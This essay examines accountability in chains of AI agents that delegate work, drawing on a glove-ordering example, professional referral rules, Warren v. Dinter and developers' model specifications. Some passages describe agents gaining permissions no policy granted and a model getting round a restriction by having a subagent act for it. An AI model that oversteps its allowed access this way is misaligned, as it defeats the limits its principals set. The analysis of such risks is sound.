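# Accountability when AI agents delegate tasks to other AI agents

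## What a delegated call is and how accountability gets lost

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code, placing an order or calling another agent. A person gives the agent a goal, usually in ordinary language, and leaves most of the steps to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, describes agents as pursuing goals with much less human oversight or help. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, includes only systems that can do most of their tasks independently and can break a broad objective into smaller ones.

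An agent can break an objective into parts and pass some of them to another agent, possibly one run by another company, which can delegate work in turn. If the result is bad, someone has to work out where it went wrong, explain it to whoever asked for the work, and make up for the damage. Doctors, lawyers and auditors have long had rules for this, but people are still writing the rules for agents.

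A *delegated call* is a request in which one agent hands another a task and leaves it some judgement about how to do it. The *delegator* hands over the task and the *delegatee* accepts it. A *delegation chain* is a series of delegated calls in which each delegatee may become a delegator. The *principal* is the person or organisation the whole chain acts for. A *deployer* is the person or company that runs an agent and puts it to use, so a chain with one principal can have several deployers.

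### An order for gloves

Suppose a clinic needs 400 boxes of gloves at $9 a box, or $3,600 in total. It tells its assistant, agent A, to buy them and spend at most $5,000. A delegates the purchase to agent B, which belongs to another firm. B has to order by the case, so it asks agent C, which belongs to a third firm, how many boxes are in a case. C answers 10, but a case holds 100. B orders 40 cases, and the clinic receives 4,000 boxes and a bill for $36,000, which is $32,400 more than the 400 boxes would have cost.

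The clinic is the principal and, because it runs A, also A's deployer. The other two firms deploy B and C, and the clinic may never have heard of the third firm.

B's question to C looks like a simple lookup, but whether it counts as a delegated call depends on whether C is a tool or an agent. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, part of the documentation for a protocol that lets agents exchange requests, distinguishes the two. A tool, such as a calculator or a database query, takes structured inputs, returns structured outputs and behaves predictably, often in a single exchange. An agent can reason, plan, use several tools and carry on a longer dialogue. If B had sent an item number to a product database, it would have been making a tool call, and a wrong figure would have been a fault in the data. Instead, C had to decide which product B meant, where to look and whether the source was good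 enough. These are small judgements, but somebody should be able to ask about them afterwards.

Delegation also differs from splitting up a task. A program that sorts a long list by cutting it in half splits the task without giving any part of the program new powers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, and so involves accountability for the outcome. When A handed over the purchase, B gained the power to commit the clinic's money and a duty to use it properly.

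How much this matters depends on the task. Two of the characteristics on Tomašev and colleagues' list apply to the gloves. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how easily someone can undo the effects. Checking the supplier's listing would probably have exposed C's error, while getting a supplier to take back 3,600 surplus boxes would be harder. The best time to catch the mistake was therefore before the order, at a point in the chain that the clinic could not see.

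### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" almost interchangeably, but in a chain of agents the differences between them cost money. *Responsibility* is the duty to see that a task is done properly. *Accountability* means being identifiable, having to explain what one did, and facing consequences for it. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm.

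Responsibility, accountability and liability can easily exist without one another. B took on responsibility for buying the right number of gloves when it accepted the task. Someone is accountable for the result only if the clinic can find the firm behind B, get an explanation from it, and act if the explanation is poor. Liability depends on contracts and courts, and it can fall on a firm that made no mistake.

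The most useful definition of accountability comes from political science, in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which set out to establish whether European Union institutions answered to anyone. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever has standing to ask for an account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get people redress.

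By this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. All three firms could publish all their logs, and still no one would be obliged to answer the clinic. Bovens also assumes that the actor is a person or an organisation. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, often a fluent one, but it has no money or career to lose. Consequences therefore have to reach a deployer, or some substitute that engineers and lawyers construct for the purpose.

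Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens as leaving four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the glove order, the answers differ at each link. C's deployer might owe B's deployer an explanation for a wrong fact. B's deployer might owe the clinic one for spending $36,000 based on a figure that B never checked. Whoever set up A at the clinic might have to tell the clinic's management why A delegated the purchase without a safeguard. These are at least three separate failures, each to be explained to different people, and asking which one agent was responsible hides that.

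### What went missing along the way

When AI agents delegate tasks to other agents, the limits of the authority the principal gave can get lost, along with the knowledge of who did what and the consequences for whoever made a mistake.

The clinic set a ceiling of $5,000, but suppose that A's request to B named only the gloves and the quantity. Nothing would then have prevented C's wrong answer from leading to a $36,000 order. If the ceiling had been included with the task, in a credential that a payment system could enforce, the system would have refused the order and the mistake would have caused only a delay. A limit of this kind works even when nobody suspects a mistake.

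Authority can also grow as agents pass it on. An undated article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, whose author is developing a protocol to address this problem, describes two ways this happens. In "ghost permissions", a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a second agent to summarise them, so the second agent works on customer records that no policy allowed it to access. In "scope drift", an agent with permission to read revenue figures passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. The data has left the company, though each step looked acceptable on its own. The article blames ordinary login tokens, which suit one person approving one application. In a longer chain, each additional agent either reuses the original token, which gives it too much access, or works without one and leaves no trace. The scenarios are invented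 and the author has a remedy to promote, but the mechanism is simple enough to check for in any particular system.

Information about a delegated task is lost when each firm records only its own part. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case much like the gloves. Agent A delegates to agent B, which uses a third party's component to fetch data from an outside service. The log shows B's request to the service, but not that A began the task or that the software picked the component at run time. An investigator would therefore identify only the immediate executor. In the clinic's case, the surviving record might be a purchase order in B's name that includes "10 per case" but no source for the figure, which would make C's mistake look like B's.

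Even with perfect records, the firm whose agent made the error may face no consequences. Suppose the clinic learns that C gave the wrong number. The clinic has no agreement with C's deployer, and that firm stood to lose only what it charged for a one-line answer. Unless someone passes the loss back along the chain, C will give the next buyer "10" as well. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which uses case studies, reports that people around an agent tend to treat its owner as responsible, but agents do not reliably behave as if they answer to their owners. When agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

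Fixing one of these losses does little to fix the others. If the chain has perfect logs but no spending ceiling, the clinic knows exactly what happened but is still out $32,400. Adding a ceiling without logs would save the money, but C would keep giving the same answer.

### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is older than computing. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to tell who is morally responsible for a result. Thompson thought that the two usual responses, assigning responsibility by position in the hierarchy or assigning it to the group as a whole, both distorted the idea of responsibility.

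Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues against holding only individuals or only the organisation responsible. The first approach means punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, or letting them "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. The second makes every member equally guilty or equally innocent. He prefers to ask whether each person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

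In the glove order, the loss would have been avoided if C had answered correctly, if B had checked the figure, or if A had passed on the ceiling. Nearly everyone therefore meets the test of causation, and responsibility depends mostly on the test of ignorance. Thompson would not excuse B's deployer just because B had no information about the real case size. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable, not the particular mistake, and anyone who runs a purchasing agent can expect wrong pack sizes.

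He is equally critical of the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others, and no one is responsible. The excuse may become more tempting with agents because it may be true more often. Many agents run on the same few underlying models, so a rival purchasing agent might well have taken C's answer the same way.

Thompson finds that the harm can still exceed what the individual faults, added together, seem to deserve. A wrong number, an unchecked number and an omitted line do not feel like $32,400 of wrongdoing. His remedy is to name particular people in advance as overseers of how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they leave a known defect in place. This is a good answer for an oil company or a ministry, where somebody has the power to appoint the overseer, but the clinic's chain runs through three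 firms and nobody has authority over all of them.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues recount, she listed it alongside three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) traces the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports. Each of these might not have been fatal on its own. Having so many causes makes it harder to identify who is responsible, but the entry adds that it does not remove moral responsibility, since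 many of those involved could have acted differently.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extend the problem of many hands to separate organisations joined by flows of data, which is much closer to the clinic's situation. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies it directly to AI agents. It argues that a chain of command reduces the problem in human organisations by settling who is ultimately responsible, and that multi-agent systems have no such chain. The agent at the top has nominal authority but can see little of how the others reach their results, while the agent below controls the action but has little of the context. This argument is in tension with Thompson's distrust of hierarchical blame, but both can be right, because a hierarchy reliably identifies someone to hold responsible, though not always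 the right person, and a chain of agents across companies may not identify anyone.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful. It cites corporate law, which assigns liability to the firm as a single entity rather than to its employees, as a sign that the problem is tractable. That would work well if one company ran A, B and C. If three companies ran them, courts or lawmakers would first have to decide which of them to treat as the firm, or create a new entity covering all three.

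### Why longer chains are worse

Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long delegation chains. As the distance grows between what the principal intended and what the last agent does, no one can reasonably expect the principal to audit every agent in between. They propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the principal for new authority.

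They explain this partly with the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. For a current agent, they argue, the zone covers roughly any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. An order for 40 cases of gloves does neither. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through several agents, each acting as what they call an "unthinking router".

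*Many hands make many fingers to point* (Slota, Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 people from AI research, law and policy about accountability for AI systems. The interviews suggest that when agency spreads across many parties, users without deep technical knowledge lose the ability to challenge a result that affects them. The interviews were about the teams that build and regulate AI systems, so this finding applies to agent chains only by analogy.

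The longer the chain of handovers, the more likely an instruction is to be altered along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover keeps the instruction intact 98% of the time and that failures at different handovers are independent. The probability that the instruction survives five handovers is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%. About one chain in ten delivers something other than what the principal asked for, even though each handover is highly reliable. The probability that the instruction stays intact falls to about 82% with ten handovers and about 67% with twenty.

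The 98% figure is invented, and real chains will depart from the simple multiplication. Agents that share a model may fail on the same instructions, so more chains would have no garbled instructions than the calculation predicts, but the remaining failures would be harder for any of the agents to catch. An agent that noticed a missing ceiling and asked about it would repair a loss from earlier in the chain. The calculation also covers only garbled instructions, and the glove order went wrong even though "400 boxes" reached B intact, with the clinic receiving 4,000.

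## How doctors, lawyers and auditors share responsibility when they refer or consult

Doctors, lawyers and auditors also hand work to people they have never met, and what the other person receives is often incomplete. Over many decades, their professions have worked out who is responsible for what. Most of the rules depend on which of four arrangements two colleagues have made: a consultation, a referral, delegation under supervision, or the handover of a whole case.

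### Four arrangements

Suppose a family doctor phones a cardiologist to ask whether a certain drug would be safe for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, and then decides whether to prescribe it. This is a *consultation*, in which one expert asks another for advice but keeps the decision. Under the American Academy of Family Physicians' policy *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care*, the consultant makes written recommendations and the requesting doctor weighs them alongside the patient's preferences and any other opinions. The family doctor is responsible for the treatment, while the cardiologist is responsible for the advice.

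Sending the patient to the cardiologist for treatment is a *referral*, and the cardiologist makes the decisions about the heart. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, defines referral in *Delegation and referral* as arranging for another professional or service to take over part or all of a patient's care. The family doctor may still be treating the same patient for diabetes, so the GMC wants the patient to know who is responsible for their care overall.

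In *delegation under supervision*, the doctor asks a less senior colleague, perhaps a physician associate, to check the patient's blood pressure each week on the doctor's behalf. The doctor is accountable for choosing the colleague and for the instructions, and the colleague is accountable for doing the job safely.

In a *handover*, a doctor passes on the whole case, for example when going off shift or leaving the practice. The first doctor's responsibility ends, which is safe only if someone else has taken responsibility. MDDUS, an organisation that defends British doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, reminds them to check, where practical, that a named clinician or team has taken over. Otherwise, each doctor may believe the other is responsible for the patient.

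Under the GMC's rules, a doctor who delegates or refers is accountable for the decision to do so, for the steps taken to keep the patient safe, and for the instructions. A doctor who has done all this properly is not accountable for what the colleague then does or fails to do. The colleague must ask questions if the task is unclear. If they come to doubt that they can do it safely, even after agreeing to it, they must get help or ask someone more experienced to take over. In the glove order, these rules would make agent A's deployer accountable for leaving out the $5,000 ceiling, because that was a fault in the instructions, but not for agent C's wrong number.

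In January 2024, the GMC narrowed its rule on who remains responsible for a patient's overall care after delegation. Its withdrawn guidance, *Delegation and referral* (2013), said that anyone who delegated care was "still responsible for the overall management of the patient". The current text applies this only to the responsible consultant or clinician. The new wording probably fits hospitals better, since a junior doctor who asks a nurse to take blood was never managing the patient's overall care. It gives overall responsibility to whoever holds that role before care is delegated, so it works only if somebody holds it.

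American doctors have a looser equivalent. In Opinion 1.2.3 of its Code of Medical Ethics, the American Medical Association (AMA) tells doctors to consult or refer only to people with the right knowledge, skills and licence, to share health information within the limits of confidentiality, and to explain the reasons to the patient, who may choose someone else. The AMA's *Collaborative Care* (2022) adds that a team needs a clinical leader who makes sure the team as a whole works. These opinions are ethics guidance, and the AMA's *Opinions on Patient-Physician Relationships* states that they are not intended as rules of law. The GMC has more power over its doctors, because a British doctor who falls seriously short can lose the right to practise, though the GMC does not treat every departure from its guidance as serious. It expects doctors to be able to explain and justify what they did, which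 is close to Bovens's definition of accountability, with the regulator as the forum.

### What lawyers do about referral fees

Lawyers often earn money from a referral, so their rules cover who pays and who bears the risk in more detail. Every state bases its binding rules mainly on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules, with variations, according to the ABA Journal's *Sharing fees with a lawyer outside the firm is OK*.

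A comment to Rule 1.1, on competence, covers bringing in lawyers from outside the firm. Under the version that Illinois Courts publish, the first lawyer should ordinarily obtain the client's informed consent and must reasonably believe that the outside lawyers' work will contribute to competent and ethical representation. *Competence*, an annotated edition of the rule, records that the ABA added this comment only in 2012.

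Rule 1.5(e) covers how lawyers may split a fee. Suppose a lawyer who mostly writes wills refers an injury case to a trial lawyer, who wins, earns $90,000 and wants to give the first lawyer a third. The two may split the fee in proportion to the work each did, but the first lawyer made only one phone call, which doesn't justify $30,000. If both lawyers instead accept joint responsibility for the case, the first lawyer can take the $30,000 but must answer for the trial lawyer's mistakes. Under the Wisconsin rule, as published by the Wisconsin Court System, a referring lawyer who takes a fee has the same ethical responsibility as if the two were partners in one firm. The client must consent in writing, knowing each lawyer's share and whether the overall fee will go up.

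Under the rule, a lawyer who collects a referral fee accepts a risk in return, because the lawyer may have to pay for the colleague's mistakes. This gives the lawyer a good reason to choose the colleague carefully, so the client does not have to take the recommendation on trust. In the glove order, neither B's deployer nor C's had taken on any of the other's risk.

In a law firm, Rule 5.1 requires a supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers follow the professional rules. Supervisors are personally responsible for a junior's breach only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Under Rule 5.3, lawyers have the same duties when they supervise people who are not lawyers, including outside services such as a document storage company. Rule 5.3 is the lawyers' rule closest to the situation of an AI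 agent, because a state bar cannot disbar a paralegal and can respond to a paralegal's misconduct only by disciplining the lawyer responsible for supervision.

### Why one auditor signs for everyone

Auditors of large companies routinely work in chains. A manufacturer with subsidiaries in twelve countries may have a different audit firm in each. The profession calls these firms component auditors, and a group auditor gives the opinion on the combined accounts. The international standard for this work, ISA 600 (Revised), applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023.

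The group auditor is responsible for the whole opinion. The partner in charge must direct and supervise the component auditors and review their work. The published report may not mention a component auditor unless the law requires it, and even then the group auditor must add that the mention does not reduce its own responsibility. If a component auditor in Brazil misses a fraud, the shareholders can bring their complaint to the firm that signed the report, and that firm cannot excuse itself by saying that another auditor was responsible for the Brazilian figures.

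American auditing standards for listed companies also let the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm by disclosing the division in its report, along with how much of the company the other firm audited. Investors then know which firm is responsible for which part, but they have to deal with two firms.

This differs sharply from the GMC's rule, under which a careful doctor does not answer for the colleague's errors. The most likely reason is that a patient meets the cardiologist, can ask questions, and can complain about that doctor by name, whereas a shareholder never meets the auditor in Brazil and has no way to judge the work. The group auditor can set the instructions, inspect the files, and decline to give a clean opinion if the evidence is insufficient. The clinic that ordered the gloves had never heard of C's deployer, so its position was much more like the shareholder's.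 Tomašev and colleagues propose making agents fully liable for everything downstream, which is close to the group auditor's liability. But a group auditor can inspect the work it vouches for, while an agent that accepts liability for a chain it cannot inspect has no way to assess the risk it is taking.

### Curbside advice

The four arrangements are harder to tell apart in a hospital than on paper. In a "curbside" consultation, one doctor asks another for advice about a patient whom the second doctor never examined. *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) describes curbsides as ubiquitous in modern medicine and notes that doctors mostly learn to do them by watching others, since no consensus exists on best practice.

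Doctors ask for this kind of advice because it is fast and often good enough. *Transforming healthcare delivery* studied a phone service that connects family doctors and nurse practitioners with specialists. It surveyed the callers after 608 consultations, and they judged that 84% of the calls had saved the patient an in-person referral. Nobody examined the patients afterwards to see whether the advice had been right.

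A team at Denver Health, a public hospital in Colorado, made such a check in *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013). Hospitalists (doctors who work only with patients in hospital) took curbside questions as usual and wrote down what the caller told them. A second hospitalist, who knew only the patient's identity and the question, then examined the same patient within hours and read the records. The two compared notes on each of the 47 patients.

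In 24 of the 47 cases (51%), the caller had given the first hospitalist wrong or incomplete information. The formal consultation changed the patient's treatment in 22 of those 24 cases, compared with 6 of the 23 in which the information was accurate and complete. All ten major changes were in cases with wrong or incomplete information. Neither the caller's seniority nor the number of questions the hospitalist asked made a difference.

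In one case, the caller asked the wrong question, which was worse than getting a fact wrong. The caller wanted to know when to repeat a chest X-ray, but the patient had sepsis from a drug-resistant organism and needed a different antibiotic. An adviser who answers only the question asked cannot catch this kind of error, however good the answer is.

The study was small and took place at one hospital, where many of the doctors who called were still in training. The first hospitalist also couldn't look at the patient's records, which a doctor giving curbside advice in ordinary practice might do. Errors may therefore be less common elsewhere. But these limitations don't easily explain the gap between 22 of 24 and 6 of 23, which suggests that bad information does more harm than bad reasoning by the adviser.

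### *Warren v. Dinter*

Insurers long saw almost no legal risk in such calls. According to the MPL Association, which represents medical liability insurers, courts generally held that doctors owed a duty only to patients with whom they had a relationship. The Minnesota Supreme Court (2019) unsettled this view in *Warren v. Dinter*.

In August 2014 Susan Warren went to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner, ordered tests, found a very high white blood cell count, and concluded that Warren had an infection and needed to be hospitalized. Simon could not admit her, so she phoned the local hospital, which was run by another company. The hospital put her through to Richard Dinter, one of three hospitalists on call, whom she did not know.

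They spoke for about ten minutes and later gave conflicting accounts of the conversation. Simon testified that she asked Dinter to admit Warren and that he said there was no need. Dinter testified that she only asked whether Warren should be admitted, and that he replied "to what end?" They agreed that he had attributed the results to diabetes. Simon still had doubts and asked a doctor at her own clinic, who thought that diabetes could explain the white cell count. Simon then sent Warren home. Three days later, Warren's son found her dead. She had died of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

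The son sued Dinter and the hospital. He had sued the clinic separately, and the clinic settled. Two lower courts threw out the claim against Dinter and the hospital because Dinter had never been Warren's doctor. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed them, holding that a doctor owes a duty of care when it is reasonably foreseeable that the patient will rely on the doctor's decision and be harmed if it is negligent. The judges relied partly on an earlier case in which a lawyer told a woman in an informal meeting that she had no claim. She believed him and missed the deadline for suing. The lawyer owed her a duty even though she had never formally become his client.

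The Minnesota Supreme Court held only that the claim against Dinter could go to trial, not that Dinter had been negligent. It expressly declined to rule on curbside advice, where one doctor informally asks a colleague's opinion, because it did not consider this call an example. Simon had followed the hospital's procedure for admissions, and Dinter had used the hospital's power to refuse the patient a bed. Minnesota is also in the minority in allowing such claims without a doctor-patient relationship. Many states still require one, and in Kansas a doctor who gives an informal opinion to the treating doctor owes the patient no duty of care.

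Two judges dissented. They pointed out that Dinter had no access to the records and had spoken only to Simon, a nurse practitioner who had examined the patient, held the test results and owed the patient her own duty. They argued that he could reasonably have expected Simon, if she disagreed with him, to send the patient to the emergency room, where doctors could observe the patient. They also noted that Simon had sought a second opinion. The majority answered that one professional's breach does not excuse another's, because otherwise a hospitalist would have a standard of care but no legal obligation to meet it.

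The main question is whether an adviser is still responsible to a patient when a competent person stands between them. The majority has the better argument where the person who takes the call controls something the caller needs, as Dinter controlled the beds. The dissent is more persuasive about plain advice, which a caller is free to ignore and well placed to check. In a chain of agents, the same reasoning can easily leave nobody responsible. C could assume that B would check the pack size, B could assume that C had looked it up properly, and both assumptions would sound reasonable. C was closer to a curbside adviser than to Dinter because it controlled nothing B needed, but B was far less able than Simon to notice that the answer was odd.

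Critics fear that the ruling will make doctors stop giving colleagues informal advice, known as curbside consultation. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, argues that a test based on foreseeable harm is too broad and could end the practice. One of the lower courts had the same worry, according to the AMA's *More physicians being sued by patients they've never treated*. There is little sign of this so far. Gwiazdon and Stead still found curbside consultation to be widespread seven years later, although they work in Massachusetts, where Minnesota's ruling is not binding.

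### The form of a handover

A fixed format might help, since so many calls contain wrong or missing information. The best-known test of this idea is the I-PASS study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues, 2014). It introduced a standard handover for trainee (resident) doctors at nine hospitals and measured errors before and after.

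*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* expands I-PASS as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by receiver. The first four are a checklist for the outgoing doctor. For the last, the arriving doctor repeats the essentials back, so that both find out immediately if something has gone missing.

Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Preventable injuries from errors fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, or roughly one fewer injury for every 70 admissions, according to Medical Xpress (2014), which reported that the study covered 10,740 admissions. Handovers took no longer than before, and doctors spent as much time with their patients.

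Starmer and colleagues were right to write only that the programme was "associated with" these reductions. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so other improvements during the same period may account for part of the drop. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, and the study cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of being observed.

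*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), a later study, should lower expectations further, because it found lasting improvement in handovers without a measurable gain for patients. It examined 705 written handovers in orthopaedics. Eighteen months after the intervention, the handovers were still markedly better on eight of the nine elements the team had targeted, but readmissions and infections had not changed significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a benefit, since such complications are fairly rare and have many causes besides a poor handover.

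### Whether anybody reports back

Referrals also commonly fail because the patient never arrives, or because the specialist never tells the first doctor what happened.

In one mobile primary care programme that *No Roadblocks* describes, doctors and nurses made 1,475 referrals, and 997 of them (67.6%) ended in a completed appointment or service. Most of the others were approved but went no further. *A Health Records Review of Outpatient Referrals from the Emergency Department* found that a hospital lost track of a smaller share, 16.6%, of the patients its emergency department had sent home with a referral to a specialist. Earlier studies of emergency patients had found losses of 24% to 63%. The hospital's rate was lower partly because about a third of its patients went to the two most reliable clinics.

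*Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes*, a 2012 review, cites studies in which specialists sent no feedback on 15% to 45% of referrals. If 67.6% of patients complete the referral, and specialists report back on 55% to 85% of those they see, then roughly 37% to 57% of referrals end with both a visit and a report. The figures come from different places and years, so this range is only a guess for any particular health system. Still, referrals may lead to both a visit and a report only about half the time, even though the doctors involved are licensed, keep records, have legal duties and treat patients who can complain.

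### The duties and what enforces them

The codes differ in detail, but seven duties recur in some form. Someone who passes on work should choose a competent colleague, state the question, provide what the colleague needs, obtain consent and disclose any fee. The colleague should report back. One named person should stay in charge throughout.

The duty to choose a competent colleague is enforced mainly through licensing. The GMC forbids doctors to refer a patient to anyone they know to be suspended or struck off, and a doctor who wants to use an unregulated service must be confident that someone checks its safety and quality. The register lets a doctor refer a patient to a stranger without having to investigate the stranger first.

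The GMC requires doctors to give clear instructions about what a colleague should do and by when, but it is unlikely to hear about a vague request unless the request leads to serious harm. In practice, it is mostly colleagues who enforce the standard, by asking what the caller means or insisting on seeing the patient. In the Denver study, the hospitalists judged 18 of the 47 questions too complicated for a curbside answer, and an independent doctor agreed about 17 of them. The hospitalists were good at recognising hard questions but could not tell when the facts they were given were wrong.

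Institutions focus more on whether the necessary information gets through. AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) recounts that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a standard approach to handovers, and that the body that accredits residents' training programmes added its own requirement in 2010. A hospital that ignores these requirements risks its accreditation. Confidentiality can limit what a doctor passes on, but if a patient refuses to let the doctor share something essential to safe care, the GMC says the doctor should explain that the referral cannot go ahead without it.

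Consent is partly a matter for the disciplinary bodies and partly for the courts, since a client or patient who never agreed to an arrangement has grounds to complain about it. Consent also protects the person's freedom to go elsewhere. Under the AMA's opinion on referrals, a doctor may not drop a patient merely for seeing someone the doctor did not recommend.

Rules about money are enforced most strictly. Illinois Courts warn that an American lawyer who splits a fee without following the rule may lose the fee and face a malpractice claim and disciplinary charges. The law is even stricter for doctors, because paying for the referral of patients in federal health programmes is a crime in the United States.

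By contrast, reporting back depends mainly on courtesy and the hope of further referrals. Some regulators do set rules for the start of the process. Many of Canada's provincial medical colleges set deadlines for specialists to tell the referring doctor whether they can see the patient, according to the CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors in legal cases. Organisations like the CMPA and MDDUS have their own reason to remind doctors to follow up on referrals, because they pay for the legal defence when neither office does.

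Auditors have the firmest arrangement for the last duty, keeping one named person in charge. A partner signs for the whole group, and an audit regulator can fine the firm or bar the partner if the work was poor. In medicine, the GMC instructs doctors to tell patients, when referring them, who is responsible for their overall care, if it is no longer the referring doctor, and whom to contact with questions. Patients can then help enforce the duty, because they know whom to call if nothing happens.

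## What language model agents do when they consult and hand over work

No professional body registers AI agents or can bar one from practising. The closest thing an agent has to a code of conduct is the document in which its model's developer describes how the model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such a document and train their models on it. Several experiments have tested how agents work together, and in most of them the agents fall well short of what a hospital would expect of its doctors.

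### The developers' rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which contains Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, uses "principal" in a wider sense to mean anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three kinds of principal are Anthropic, the *operator* (a company or person that builds a product on Claude) and the *user*. Operators and users are defined by their role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are, so another AI agent can be either.

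When a Claude agent, the *orchestrator*, sends parts of a large task to other copies of Claude, its *subagents*, it acts as the operator or user for each of them. A subagent should follow the orchestrator's reasonable instructions, much as an employee follows a manager's. The subagents' replies don't have this authority, so the orchestrator should treat them, including any instructions they contain, as information to consider when deciding what to do, as it would search results.

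This resembles a consultation between doctors, where the cardiologist advises and the family doctor decides. In the glove order, C's answer of 10 boxes per case would be information, and B would have to decide how far to trust it. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should judge information by its source, so it can reasonably rely on a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of a low-quality website. The reliability of an unfamiliar agent that answers fluently is harder to judge than that of either.

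Anthropic's constitution gives the example of an orchestrator with its own subagents, but it is less clear about calls between different companies' agents. When one company's agent, A, calls another's, B, B might treat A as a user, whose instructions count. Or it might treat A as a "non-principal agent", such as one negotiating for the other side, whose instructions it need not follow. Anthropic asks Claude to use discernment where roles are ambiguous and expects to give more detailed guidance later.

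The choice matters because the constitution ties trust to accountability. Operators get more trust than users partly because they accept Anthropic's usage policies and, with them, responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms. An orchestrator can occupy the operator's position without having accepted those policies or that responsibility. This does little harm when one company runs the whole chain, since that company has accepted the policies. But if the orchestrator belongs to an unknown party, the subagent may be trusting someone who hasn't.

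OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar result through a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that each has an authority level used to settle conflicts. In the 2025 version, tool output has no authority by default, so a subagent's reply that arrives as tool output is also just information.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Under one new note, a model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, an agent barred from sending a customer list outside the company may not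 have a subagent send it.

Another change lets users override the principle that an agent should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. This used to be a root-level principle, which users could not override. If a subagent's "user" is another agent, that agent might now be able to waive the principle, although the change may make little difference in practice.

The new Spec requires a model to keep strictly to limits that a user has agreed to. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a model that is about to book a business trip to London. It must first propose a budget, capped at $4,000, and a 24-hour period to finish, then stay within both even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. This rule would have stopped A itself from spending more than the clinic's $5,000 ceiling, but A's mistake was to leave that ceiling out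 of its request to B. The note on delegation is aimed at evasion, and it isn't clear that it covers carelessness.

These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Chains of delegation can already be long. OpenAI's subagent service allows three subagents to be active at once by default, but subagents can create further subagents, with no fixed limit on the number of levels, according to its documentation, *Multi-agent*.

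### Agreement without checking

Some medical AI systems imitate a case conference. Language models play specialists such as a cardiologist and a radiologist, discuss their opinions and settle on an answer. If the models agree, a doctor reading the result may take this as a sign that several experts have checked the evidence.

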